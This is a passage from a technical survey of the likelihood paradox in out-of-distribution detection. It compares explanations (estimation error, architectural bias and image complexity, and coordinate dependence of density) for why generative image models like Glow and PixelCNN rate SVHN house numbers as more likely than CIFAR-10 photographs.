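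The 2018 Glow was much further from the true distribution than the model in the counting example. If CIFAR-10's entropy is at most 2.37 bits per dimension, it has at most about 2^7280 typical photographs. Glow gives each of them a probability of about 2^−10640, so they receive at most about 2^−3360 of its probability in total. This count is as rough as the earlier one for house numbers, but it suggests that nearly every image this Glow generates is one that the source of CIFAR-10 would almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that existing models' errors may involve more than a negligible share of their probability.

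### Why equally good models may disagree

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss disagreements between models, but their argument suggests how these could arise. Suppose the million training images in the counting example show clothing, and there are two foreign sources, one with 10,000 letters and one with 10,000 digits. One model misplaces 1% of its probability on the letters, and another misplaces 1% on the digits. Both have the same average log-likelihood on new clothing images. Under the first model, the one-sided test ranks letters above clothing and detects digits perfectly. Under the second, the results for letters and digits are swapped.

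Zhang and colleagues showed that real networks can also fit the same data almost equally well but give opposite verdicts. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST from five random starting points in the usual way, and from five more with an objective that also pushed down the likelihood of MNIST digits.

| Training | Average log-likelihood, new FashionMNIST | One-sided AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
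| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| Maximum likelihood, with digits pushed down | −1,562 | 1.000 |

The difference of 12 nats is only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so this architecture can detect the digits perfectly with only a slightly worse fit. But training needed examples of the digits to find that solution.

Ordinary training gave the wrong verdict from all five starting points, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.004. If misplaced probability landed at random, the five models should have disagreed. Something in the architecture or training must put it in the same place each time. Zhang and colleagues suspect the combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training. Kamkari and colleagues similarly write that, without such a bias, it might seem "an unbelievable coincidence" that the misplaced density falls on the foreign dataset. Estimation error therefore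 explains why models can give different verdicts on the same pair, but not which verdict each model will give.

### A wrong model that detects better than the right one

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so a learned model cannot be compared with it directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the distribution of a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10 as the true one. They generated 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for 50 epochs, stopping early so that the new model would be clearly wrong. They then tested how well each model separated 10,000 further generated images from CelebA faces.

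| Model | Bits per dimension, generated images | One-sided AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original Glow (the true density) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Smaller Glow, trained on its samples | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The smaller model gave lower likelihoods to both kinds of image, but the likelihoods of the faces fell further, so the two groups overlapped less. This can happen because the original Glow gives every face some density, so its support includes the faces. When supports overlap, the true density may not be the best score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating samples of p from samples of q is the ratio p(x)/q(x). A wrong model can therefore separate the two better than the correct one if its likelihoods rank images more as this ratio does.

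Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the effect is easy to calculate. The training data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and the foreign data from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. Under the correct model, the one-sided AUROC is 0.86. Under a model wrongly centred at −1, it is 0.92, practically the maximum. Moving the centre further left makes the model arbitrarily bad without harming detection. A model centred at 1 fits the training data as well as the one at −1, but its AUROC is 0.50 because its centre is halfway between those of the two sources. Two equally wrong models can therefore give very different verdicts even without thin regions or high dimensions.

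Zhang and colleagues take a wrong model's ability to beat the right one as a reason to doubt that the supports of real datasets overlap. But in their own experiment the supports overlap and both models still detect the faces almost perfectly, so overlap can be harmless. The difference between 0.96 and 0.98 also comes from only one retrained model and one foreign dataset.

Later work on real training data likewise found that a better fit doesn't always improve detection. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, trained a Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the traffic signs of GTSRB. Its one-sided AUROC fell from 0.63 after 50 epochs to 0.55 after full training. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected poorly, but among those with better likelihoods, detection eventually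 declined as likelihood improved.

These results don't refute the estimation-error view, which implies that detection would succeed with a perfect model, but not that every improvement to a model will improve detection. They do make the view less useful in practice, because a better score on held-out data doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

### Scoring a model's own samples

Kamkari and colleagues agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, and that the misplaced density carries very little probability. But they reject poor fit as the cause. They tested this with a flow that has more flexible coupling layers than Glow's, replacing the real in-distribution images with images the flow had generated, which it fits perfectly by definition.

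| Trained on | Foreign images | One-sided AUROC, real in-distribution images | One-sided AUROC, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.239 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 |

When the flow is treated as the true distribution, the reversals remain and often become worse, so a reversal doesn't require a mismatch between the model and the in-distribution data. But this doesn't show that the actual distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high density. If the flow has wrongly put density on house numbers, the distribution assumed to be true includes that error.

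The fourth row is evidence of poor fit. Under the flow trained on MNIST, real digits are always more likely than clothing, but generated digits are almost always less likely than clothing. If the flow had learned the distribution of MNIST, real and generated digits would have similar likelihoods. The dispute is also partly about what "poor fit" means. Kamkari and colleagues count a model as good if it matches the true distribution everywhere except in a region of tiny volume, and the counting example describes an error in such a region.

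The CelebA faces give opposite results in the two studies that used generated images. Zhang and colleagues' original Glow separates the faces from its own samples with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.239 for Kamkari and colleagues' flow. Neither model has any estimation error relative to its own samples. The two studies prepared CelebA differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Typicality as a correction for a known error

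The typicality test's success on SVHN doesn't show which of the two views is correct. Zhang and colleagues expect the test to work there even if the typical set hypothesis is wrong. If a model mistakenly gives out-of-distribution images very high likelihoods, while new in-distribution images score about the same as the training images, the test can flag the out-of-distribution images by their distance from the training average. They see the test as a correction for a known bias of the model.

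Such a correction depends on what likelihoods the model wrongly assigns to the out-of-distribution images. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, PixelCNN gave NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing. If the true source of FashionMNIST never produces letters, those likelihoods are as wrong as the high ones that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives to house numbers. The typicality test can't detect this error, because the letters' likelihoods are typical of clothing.

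## The view that architecture and image complexity are at fault

The estimation-error view doesn't explain why models misplace density on the same images each time. Kirichenko and colleagues object that the typical set argument explains how a model can give atypical images a high likelihood, but not why those images should be ordinary pictures from other datasets. They attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. On this view, most of the likelihood an image model assigns comes from predicting pixels from nearby pixels. Such predictions also work on pictures from other datasets, and they work best on simple pictures, so simple datasets get high likelihoods whatever the training set.

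### How coupling layers raise the likelihood

Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows built from coupling layers, mainly RealNVP. Each layer uses the unchanged part of its input to shift and scale the rest, the hidden part x:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

Here t is the shift and s is the log-scale. Large values of s raise the likelihood through the volume term, but they also magnify y, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow assigns low density to vectors far from zero. A layer can combine a large s with a small y only if x + t is close to zero, which means −t is an accurate prediction of the hidden values.

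In a layer that feeds straight into the Gaussian, if the prediction for a single value misses by r, the log-density is s − r²·exp(2s)/2 plus a constant. This is highest when the scale exp(s) is 1/|r|. The log-density is then −log |r| plus a constant, so halving the error adds one bit. In this simplified picture, the gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the 2018 Glow means the errors on house numbers are about half as large as those on photographs.

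The layers make this prediction easy. RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and co-authors trained a two-layer version on FashionMNIST and found that it also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. The scales were largest on the background and on large patches of one colour. Glow hides whole channels, but it first moves interleaved pixels into separate channels, so the hidden values also have visible neighbours.

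A second mechanism doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels. In another RealNVP, each layer had to predict the top half of the image from the bottom half or the reverse. The first layer predicted its half poorly. The second and third layers predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, although one half of a digit doesn't determine the other. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. The flow learned this encoding from clothing images, but it also works on digits. Kirichenko and co-authors call this mechanism coupling-layer co-adaptation.

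The flows do learn something specific to their training images. The same group used a RealNVP trained on CelebA faces to convert house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs into vectors, then replaced the entries for a central 10-by-10-pixel square with random draws. When they ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the square. Yet a RealNVP trained on CelebA still gives most house numbers a higher likelihood than faces.

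### Changes to the layers that altered the verdict

If local prediction and co-adaptation cause the reversals, blocking them should improve the verdicts. Kirichenko and co-authors built three eight-layer RealNVPs that differed only in which part of its input each layer hid. The version with a checkerboard pattern assigned higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, and to house numbers than to faces. Hiding one half of the image at a time narrowed both reversals. The third design, the cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the one before, so information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. This design gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but it still gave faces a slightly lower likelihood than house numbers.

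They also narrowed the network inside each coupling layer to a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 dimensions. All three versions gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. Tighter bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits but left that of clothing unchanged. With 10 dimensions, the middle layers' predictions for a digit began to look like clothing. On CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 dimensions reduced the reversal for house numbers but did not remove it.

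In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) changed the architecture more drastically. They replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent. The new Glow modelled FashionMNIST less well than the convolutional one, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9, but its one-sided AUROC for detecting MNIST was 0.81, against 0.15. Just and Ghosal's small MAF, which also uses fully connected networks, had likewise detected digits fairly well.

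The two Glows differed in more than convolution. The fully connected one had 8 blocks at each scale instead of 32, and its mixing matrices stayed at their random starting values. Switching to a fully connected Glow also mattered less on colour images, where the likelihoods of one trained on CIFAR-10 still had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with those of convolutional Glows.

Changing the input can help as much as changing the layers. Kirichenko and co-authors trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. The one-sided AUROC rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.9999 on features for CelebA against SVHN, and from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The classifier's training on labelled objects may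 explain much of it.

A reviewer told Kirichenko and colleagues that some of their conclusions were too general. In the published version, they focus on coupling-layer flows and only hypothesize that their conclusions extend to other flows.

### Low-level and high-level features

Schirrmeister and co-authors argue more broadly that convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any set of natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood. To test this, they measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood and turned the frequencies of these differences into a crude score for the whole image. The score's rank correlation with Glow's likelihoods was above 0.83. Correlations were higher still, above 0.95, for a small Glow that treated each image as sixteen unrelated patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

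They also used Fourier transforms to split images into amplitudes, which record how strong each spatial frequency is, and phases, which record where the patterns lie. They then combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. The resulting image looks like the second picture, but its likelihood under Glow correlated with the first picture's likelihood (above 0.8) far more than with the second's (less than 0.05).

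Glow's design can separate fine detail from larger structure. The model works at three scales. After each of the first two, it sets aside half of the remaining values and passes on the rest, so the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions, one from each scale. Schirrmeister and colleagues used each contribution as a one-sided score for Glows trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Whole likelihood | First scale (16 × 16) | Second scale (8 × 8) | Final scale (4 × 4) |
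|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

For house numbers, the final scale's contribution to the likelihood gives the opposite verdict to the whole likelihood. The final scale holds a quarter of the values, but its contribution varies much less between images than those of the earlier scales, so it has little influence on the sum. It also depends most on the training set. Between Glows trained on different datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.99 for whole likelihoods but only 0.26 for final-scale contributions.

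Local detail also dominates in autoregressive models. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compares a full PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel from only the 24 nearest pixels above it and to its left. Images generated by the local model have plausible textures but no recognisable content. The table gives bits per dimension. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

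| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Context beyond the small window improves the score on new CIFAR-10 images by 0.13 bits per dimension and hardly changes the scores on images from other datasets. Under the full model, SVHN still scores 0.99 better than CIFAR-10, so the wider context reduces the reversal by only about an eighth. It matters more for CelebA, where the gap from CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Faces score 0.10 worse than CIFAR-10 images under the local model and 0.21 worse under the full one.

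Widening the window on FashionMNIST from two to five pixels in each direction improved the score on clothing from 2.93 to 2.88 and worsened the score on digits from 1.48 to 1.51. Larger patterns therefore help distinguish the datasets but make up a small part of the likelihood.

In a VAE, an image scores well if the decoder can rebuild it from its code. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) studied VAEs with several layers of codes, in which the lowest layer holds fine detail and the highest holds the general content. One trained on FashionMNIST rebuilt MNIST digits surprisingly well. When they discarded the lower codes and let the model fill them in from the higher ones, the rebuilt digits resembled clothing. They also trained one VAE on clothing and another on digits and gave both the same images. The two networks' features correlated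 strongly in the early layers and less strongly in the later ones.

The lower codes contain more numbers than the higher ones, so they dominate the VAE's bound. Havtorn and co-authors measured the effect of discarding the lower codes in BIVA, a hierarchical VAE with ten layers of codes, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Codes filled in from higher layers | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 | 2.35 |
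| Lowest layer | 8.74 | 6.62 |
| Two lowest layers | 19.7 | 25.1 |

House numbers score worse than photographs on average when the two lowest layers are filled in. The ranking reversed at the same point in a simpler hierarchical VAE. But the bounds are then very loose, and the two datasets' scores still overlapped.

The bias can be similar across architectures. On the ordinary bounds, house numbers score 1.11 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10 images under BIVA and 1.12 better under the simpler VAE. The difference was 1.07 under the 2018 Glow.

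### Compressed size as a measure of complexity

Pixels in a simple image are easy to predict from their neighbours, so if likelihood depends mostly on such local prediction, it should fall as images become more complex. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this on twelve datasets in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing on black backgrounds. It gave the lowest likelihood to random noise and the second lowest to traffic signs.

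In a controlled version of the test, Serrà and co-authors began with noise images and averaged them over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels on a side, which left each image a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. None of these images resembled the training data, so greater similarity to that data can't explain the increase.

They measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression in standard formats such as PNG. The correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 with every compressor for models trained on CIFAR-10, and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These figures pool datasets that range from plain colours to noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. A correlation of −0.9 also leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, which is enough to determine the verdict between two datasets of similar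 complexity.

Serrà and colleagues trained both Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and compared their one-sided AUROCs on eleven foreign datasets. On ten of them, the two models differed by about 0.02 or less. Both gave 0.083 for SVHN, and they gave 0.621 and 0.624 for CelebA. The largest difference was on CIFAR-100, with 0.58 under Glow and 0.53 under PixelCNN++, probably because the comparison used CIFAR-10's training images, which Glow fitted better than new ones. Even CIFAR-10's test images looked somewhat foreign under Glow, with an AUROC of 0.56. Using test images for the comparison, Schirrmeister and co-authors obtained 0.517 for CIFAR-100 under both models.

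### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the role of complexity through the entropy terms of the decomposition. CIFAR-10 seems more varied than SVHN, so its entropy should be higher, and a large enough difference could make SVHN images more likely on average even under a perfect model. This would also explain why the reversal occurs in only one direction. But they did not measure how much of the gap comes from entropy and how much from divergence. They left that to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

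Entropy can't be the whole cause, since it is a property of a dataset, while the complexity that Serrà and co-authors measured is a property of single images. Suppose the foreign dataset consists of only 1,000 fixed noise images. Its entropy is at most 10 bits, far below that of SVHN, but Glow would still give the images very low likelihoods because they look like any other noise. Low entropy makes a high average likelihood possible, but the model must also have a small divergence from the foreign data. A bias towards smooth images would explain why that divergence is small for SVHN.

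Kamkari and colleagues, in their geometric explanation of the paradox, instead use local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary without leaving the region where the model places its density. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, it is two in the main cloud and one in the foreign cloud. Simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so they occupy a thinner region, which can have a high density even if it holds only a tiny share of the probability. Unlike entropy, intrinsic dimension can differ from one image to the next, so it can distinguish a plain picture from noise.

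Dauncey and colleagues bounded the volume that simple images occupy. By limiting the total difference between neighbouring pixel values, they showed that all of MNIST fits into a set with a volume of 10^−116, where the space of all possible images has volume 1. This bound is too loose to explain the observed likelihoods. Spreading all of a model's probability evenly over the set would give about 7.5 bits per dimension, only half a bit better than a uniform distribution over all images, while the 2018 Glow model trained on images of clothing gave MNIST 1.83.

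Some flows define their density on a surface with fewer dimensions than the image space, so the usual decomposition into entropy and divergence does not apply directly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite earlier work in which such flows, trained on FashionMNIST, correctly gave MNIST lower likelihoods. They conjecture that these flows are less sensitive to entropy.

In 2026, Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account with the experiment in which adding noise corrected the verdict on SVHN. They also proved that the gap has a lower bound, which rises with the noise.

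If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension, and no model's average score on the noisy images can fall below that. Glow's score for new CIFAR-10 images is about the same. At 0.02, the strongest noise Kim and Yoon used, the minimum is 4.40, so any model with a reasonable fit to CIFAR-10 must assign lower likelihood to the noisy house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The experiment therefore confirms that entropy can determine the verdict, but it doesn't show that low entropy caused the original reversal.

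Kim and Yoon then adjusted the noise for each image. They used a network pretrained on a large image collection to measure how closely each image resembled the training data, and gave less similar images stronger noise. This put the likelihoods in the expected order across ten dataset pairs. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. They conclude that entropy governs the order of likelihoods more than content does. In the noise-only version, though, only the pretrained network recognised unfamiliar images, while the flow ranked noise by its strength.

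### How far training changes the ranking

If image complexity determines the likelihood, the ranking of datasets by likelihood should barely depend on the training set. Dauncey and co-authors found this pattern for Glow and a diffusion model across four training sets.

The AUROCs that Kirichenko and co-authors report allow a more exact check. When one model is trained on each of two datasets, the first model's AUROC for detecting the second dataset can be added to the second model's AUROC for detecting the first. The sum would be 1 if training had no effect on how the models ranked the images, and 2 if each model detected the other's dataset perfectly.

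| Datasets | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.06 + 0.98 = 1.04 | 0.06 + 0.99 = 1.05 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.06 + 0.99 = 1.05 | 0.06 + 1.00 = 1.06 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.11 + 1.00 = 1.11 | 0.13 + 1.00 = 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.56 + 0.68 = 1.24 | 0.53 + 0.69 = 1.22 |

For SVHN and either of the other colour datasets, the sum is barely above 1. Models trained on the other datasets put the images in almost the same order as models trained on SVHN, so the nearly perfect detection by the SVHN models owes little to what they learned about house numbers. Training affects the order most for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, which are closer in complexity. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports a sum of 1.70 for this pair under PixelCNN++.

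A model trained on varied images can fit a dataset almost as well as one trained on the dataset itself. Schirrmeister and co-authors trained a Glow model on part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and diverse collection of small pictures. It reached 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.40 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Leaving the CIFAR images out of the collection made no substantial difference. Training on the dataset itself helped more for SVHN, improving the score from 2.34 to 2.07.

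### Where architectures differ

The bias towards simple images explains why so many models agree on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Disagreement is more likely when two datasets are similarly complex, because a small difference between architectures can then change the verdict. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's comparison of several image compressors built on generative models shows how large such differences can be. Every model in the table was trained on CIFAR-10 except FLIF, a standard image format that needs no training. The scores are in bits per dimension.

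| Compressor | Type | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | Standard format | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| NeLLoC | Local autoregressive model | 3.25 | 2.13 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| IDF | Flow | 3.34 | – | – | 4.18 |
| HiLLoC | Hierarchical VAE | 3.32 | 2.29 | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Bit-Swap | Hierarchical VAE | 3.78 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 5.37 |
| L3C | Multi-scale autoencoder | 3.39 | 3.17 | 4.44 | 4.97 |

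Every compressor ranks the datasets in the same order, including the one that was never trained on images. But the differences in score vary widely, even among models that fit CIFAR-10 about equally well. SVHN scores 1.03 better than CIFAR-10 under HiLLoC and only 0.22 better under L3C. ImageNet32 scores about 0.8 worse than CIFAR-10 under the local model and the flow, and about 1.6 worse under the three models that use hidden codes. The larger difference may arise because an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 finds poor codes for unfamiliar images. The typicality test depends on these differences, so it could give different verdicts under these models.

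All four trained models with complete rows gave CelebA slightly better scores than CIFAR-10 when they were trained on ImageNet32 instead. The order of two datasets this close depends on the training set even when it doesn't depend on the architecture.

Schirrmeister and co-authors found further evidence that Glow and PixelCNN++ do not share exactly the same bias. They took a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and corrected its log-likelihoods by subtracting those of a second model trained on Tiny Images. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.94 when the second model was another Glow and 0.17 when it was a PixelCNN++. They argue that subtracting PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood does not cancel Glow's bias because PixelCNN++ improves on Glow's scores much more for CIFAR images than for SVHN's house numbers.

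These experiments support the first half of the explanation, the shared bias, better than the second. Changing the masks, bottlenecks and convolutions showed that architecture can reverse a verdict, but the clear reversals all came from flow models tested on FashionMNIST against MNIST. The compressors differ in size and training as well as type, and their average scores don't show how much the likelihoods of two datasets overlap.

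The disagreement over NotMNIST letters still lacks a detailed explanation. Kirichenko and co-authors' flows tend to assign lower likelihoods to letters than to clothing, with one-sided AUROCs of 0.72 for RealNVP and 0.80 for Glow. This fits the idea that letters are far closer to clothing in complexity than digits are, so architecture could determine whether letters or clothing get the higher likelihood. But it doesn't explain why the 2019 PixelCNN gave the two almost identical likelihoods.

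## The view that density cannot decide the question

For continuous data, an image's density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, as well as on the image and its source. The choice of coordinates for images is largely a convention. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, therefore reject the assumption, shared by the explanations so far, that density is a fact about the image and its source alone. Their argument applies even to a perfect model, in any number of dimensions.

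### Rearranging densities without changing the data

Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 centimetres. The density measured by side length is 0.5 for every square. For the same squares, the density measured by area falls by a factor of three, from 0.25 for the smallest to 0.083 for the largest, because the same small increase in side length adds more area when the square is large.

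The general rule is the change-of-variables formula that flows use. If an invertible function f converts x to new coordinates, then

density at f(x) = p(x) / |det(df/dx)|

The determinant is the volume factor, and its logarithm is the volume term of a flow. If the factor is the same everywhere, as in a linear rescaling, the ranking of images by density stays the same, but if the factor varies, the ranking can change.

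Le Lan and Dinh compare anomaly detection with classification. A perfect classifier should give a photograph the same label whether it receives the pixel values or an encrypted version, since both contain the same information. They propose that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and capacity should likewise give the same verdict after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Neither the one-sided test nor the typicality test meets this standard.

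Under mild conditions, one can make any continuous distribution uniform by replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. Every point then has a density of 1, so the one-sided test gives all points the same score, and every point is perfectly typical under the typicality test. One can also choose any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number and find coordinates in which the density at x equals s(x). This requires changing only the last coordinate, stretching space along it by a factor of p(x)/s(x). Changing one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is therefore enough to produce almost any ranking.

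Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so fixing the distribution doesn't solve the problem. The annulus test can also give different verdicts under two flows that both model the training data perfectly and convert it to a standard Gaussian. One flow could map a foreign image to the centre of the Gaussian and the other could map it onto the shell, even though both assign the image the same likelihood.

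Density can also conflict with human judgement in ordinary pixel coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh constructed an image of 15,625 pixels in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values 10 units wide. About 16 are white and one or two are a particular dark grey, each group spread over a cube 1 unit wide. The white pixels are rare but tightly packed, so their density equals that of the black ones, about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A density test therefore flags the grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black, and passes the white ones, which are easy to see.

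### From RGB to HSV

Dauncey and colleagues measured the effect of a change that image software makes routinely. Instead of red, green and blue (RGB), HSV describes a pixel by its hue, saturation and value, which is a measure of brightness. Put all these quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, and let M and m be the largest and smallest of the pixel's three colour values. The value is then M, the saturation is (M − m)/M, and the hue depends on which colours are largest and smallest and on where the middle one lies between them. The volume factor for one pixel works out as

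|det| = 1 / (6 · M · (M − m))

The factor is small for bright, vivid colours and large for dark or greyish ones. With M = 0.8 and m = 0.2, the factor is 0.35, which lowers the score by 0.51 bits per dimension. With M = 0.50 and m = 0.48, the factor is 16.7, which raises the score by 1.35 bits per dimension. The change in a whole image's score is the average of the changes for its pixels.

Dauncey and colleagues calculated this change for the first 20 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, after adding a little noise to the pixel values. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. If the change were the same for every image, the test's threshold would shift by the same amount and the verdicts would stay the same. But the changes differ by up to 1.58, more than the 1.07 that separates the average scores of CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the 2018 Glow. Dauncey and colleagues conclude that the verdict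 on some images could flip just because the data are represented differently.

The calculation covers only CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't show whether HSV would remove the reversal on SVHN. To remove it, the switch to HSV would have to raise the average score of SVHN images by at least 1.07 bits per dimension more than that of CIFAR-10 images.

### What coordinates leave unchanged

The volume factor depends on the image but not on the model, so Dauncey and colleagues needed no trained model for their calculation. Switching to HSV changes an image's log-likelihood under every flow, and its bound under a VAE, by the same amount. In the decomposition of the average score, the switch changes the entropies but not the divergences. Every model's gap therefore shifts equally, so the difference between two models' gaps stays the same.

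The choice of coordinates therefore can't explain why two models disagree when both score the same RGB images, but it can determine which model fails. If the gap is −1 bit per dimension under one model and 0 under another, the foreign dataset is in the second model's blind spot. In coordinates that add 1 to both gaps, the dataset is in the first model's blind spot instead.

The volume factor doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradients used in training and out of detection scores built from those gradients. Dauncey and colleagues suggest this may be why maximizing likelihood can produce a good image generator even though an image's likelihood is a poor guide to whether it is out of distribution.

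The argument is weaker for stored images, which consist of whole numbers. PixelCNN gives each possible image a probability, and relabelling the images can't change it. Yet PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 also gives SVHN images higher probability on average, so the reversal doesn't require a continuous density. For a flow, the average density over all noisy versions of an image is likewise a probability for the stored image, which is a reason to prefer RGB coordinates to HSV. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but point out that the discretisation is also a choice. Storing 16 levels per colour value instead of 256, for example, would merge many images into one and could change how images rank by probability.

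Diffusion models provide further evidence that coordinates aren't the main cause of the reversals. Only the final-step term of the bound depends directly on the image's coordinates, unless one also redefines the noise process in the new coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues still found the familiar pattern of higher likelihoods for structured foreign images in the terms at steps 64 and 512.

Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that images outside the support of the training distribution stay outside it in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than the training data. Le Lan and Dinh, however, assume a density that is positive everywhere, as it is in most deep models. They add that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the photographs would make the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap.

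Such an overlap might have no practical effect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1/255 and a house number differs from every possible photograph by at least 0.1 per pixel value (root mean square), the noise would give the house number a density hundreds of bits per dimension below that of the photographs. By comparison, the density changes caused by converting from RGB to HSV differed by less than 2 bits per dimension. Some coordinates would reverse such a ranking, but nobody would use them to store pictures. Zhang and colleagues' reply therefore holds in practice for a perfect model of well-separated datasets, but not for existing models, whose scores for the two datasets differ by only about 1 bit per dimension.

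### Density is only half of a ratio

Li and colleagues object to density for a different reason. A detector has to estimate how probable it is that an image came from a foreign source, and by Bayes' rule this depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A density model supplies only p(x), the denominator of the ratio. The numerator is the density of anomalies, which p(x) doesn't determine, so in general p(x) doesn't determine the ratio either. A change of coordinates rescales both densities by the same volume factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh favour density ratios for this reason, though they note that a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

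In the example with Gaussians centred at 0 and 2, the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the training distribution, so the correct density model gives them the same score, but the ratio is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives lower densities to larger values of x. It therefore ranks nearly all points from least to most suspicious in the same order as the ratio, and so detects well despite fitting the training data poorly.

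Using density alone implicitly assumes a particular distribution for the foreign data, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the one-sided test achieves the best possible AUROC if foreign data are uniformly distributed wherever the training density is positive. The ratio is then a constant divided by p(x), so it is highest where the density is lowest. This result extends an argument Bishop made in the 1990s.

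Data that are uniform in one coordinate system are usually not uniform in another, so choosing coordinates means choosing which foreign data the test is best at detecting. Images drawn uniformly in RGB are random colour noise, to which Glow gives very low likelihoods. Images drawn uniformly in HSV are also noise, but with more dark and greyish pixels. Images of house numbers resemble neither kind of noise. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the foreign data uniform, but finding it would require knowing those data.

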